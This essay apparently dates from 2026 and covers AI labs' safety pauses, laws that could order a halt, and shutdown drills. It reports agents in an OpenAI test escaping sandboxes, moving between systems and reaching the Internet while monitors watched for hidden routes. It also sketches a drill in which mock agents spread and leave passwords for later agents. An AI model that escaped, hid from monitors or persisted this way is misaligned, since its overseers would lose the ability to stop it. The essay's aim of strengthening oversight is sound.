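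During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the Internet. OpenAI repaired the faults, improved its shutdown systems and resumed training on 1 October. It had found no route to the Internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. The test was serious, but OpenAI ran it and decided for itself that the results were good enough.

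OpenAI has also changed what happens when staff are unsure. In June, staff saw an alert about the hacking tests and let the tests continue. Under the August rules, the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Making a pause the default is probably the most useful change, because nobody has to prove danger first.

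Even in an hour, a thousand agents that each issue a command every ten seconds would issue 360,000 commands. On 20 September, the run continued for two hours after OpenAI had detected the escape. False alarms could make staff slower still. If OpenAI ran 10,000 tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would face ten false alarms a day and might be tempted to assume that the next one was false too. OpenAI has already loosened one set of controls for a similar reason. It withdrew a particularly persistent model from internal use, restored limited access under new controls, and then adjusted those controls to interrupt work less often.

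Anthropic's record is harder to judge. In February 2026 it gave up its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a scenario published on LessWrong, describes a new duty to delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or the lead is gone. Under that rule, a company with a two-month lead that needed six months to make a model safe could go ahead with four months of the work undone, and a company in second place would not have to wait at all.

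In November, Anthropic went further than this policy seemed to require. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company postponed the start of training from November to January, though no incident prompted the delay, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Amodei called the delay substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its models' weights from theft.

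Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an engineer's sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, so customers hardly noticed a slowdown. The engineer still believes Anthropic postponed something, because it mentioned a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

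The delay did not obviously cost shareholders money either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway. The rise is weak evidence that investors like pauses, but it counts against the idea that a pause will always lower a company's share price. Investors might react very differently to a year-long halt.

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. As Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, explains, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. The effect depends on how much faster researchers can work with the new model than with the old one:

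delay per model = waiting period × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait delays the next model by less than five days, while waits of 60 and 90 days delay it by 20 and 30 days. If it makes research three times as fast, the 14-day wait delays the next model by about nine days. The delay grows as the feedback loop gets stronger, but it can never exceed the waiting period, so 14 days is too short to restrain a very fast loop.

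Competition limits what one company can achieve by stopping. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, but that agreement might be difficult. Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic's strategy of leading the field and setting a good example. He thinks it encourages others to race towards superintelligence too, and that even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate.

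Companies have accepted delays of weeks, at least when they were frightened or embarrassed. None of the pauses in the table took an existing product away from customers. A company would face much stronger objections to withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks relied on, and nobody knows whether it would act in time.

### Who can order a halt

The European Union has the clearest legal power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and ask the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, the maximum would be almost $2 billion. But these powers cover models on the European market, so they would be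 much less useful against a dangerous training run in Texas. The procedure is also too slow for an attack that lasts two days.

American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose broadly similar duties from January 2027. Neither law gives officials the power to switch models off. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. California is seeking an injunction in its lawsuit against OpenAI, so a judge could forbid particular activities if the state proved its case.

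The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several leading companies signed with President Trump in September, is voluntary. It supports outside checks on the companies but gives nobody the power to stop them. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down, with almost no preparation. That may be true if the companies were willing to comply. If they challenged an order in court, the government would need a clear legal basis for it, and it is far from obvious which existing law would provide one.

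Since October the companies have asked for stronger rules. Amodei wants the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, and wants states to remain free to go further than Congress. Lotz reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI favours an international body that could slow AI development. None of these proposals is law yet, and members of Congress still disagree about whether federal rules should override state rules.

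### Rehearsing a shutdown

A company can test its control directly by switching its machines off. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the inability to reliably shut down a model in its definition of loss of control, and people can measure reliability. For years, Netflix has used a program that switches off its own servers at random to make sure its service survives. An AI company could hold a similar drill without telling the staff on duty when it would happen.

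Testers would start a group of harmless agents that behaved like escaped ones, spreading to machines in several data centres and leaving passwords behind for later agents. Only the outside observers would know how many there were and where. They would record how long the staff took to notice the agents and then to stop them, how many copies the staff missed, and which other services failed. They would then check whether any of the agents could get back in with the passwords left behind.

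One successful drill wouldn't prove much. Even after ten successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%. It would take roughly 300 in a row to be confident that the rate was below 1%. Companies could automate small drills and run them every day, but they would need to hold large ones with their cloud partners, because a developer can't shut down a data center it doesn't own.

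In a harder drill, a company would withdraw a widely used model for an hour, after warning its customers, to see whether hospitals and banks could manage without it. Any that couldn't would have time to arrange a substitute before a real emergency. Governments could take part by practising the shutdown order, including who signs it, which companies receive it and how an inspector confirms that the machines have stopped.
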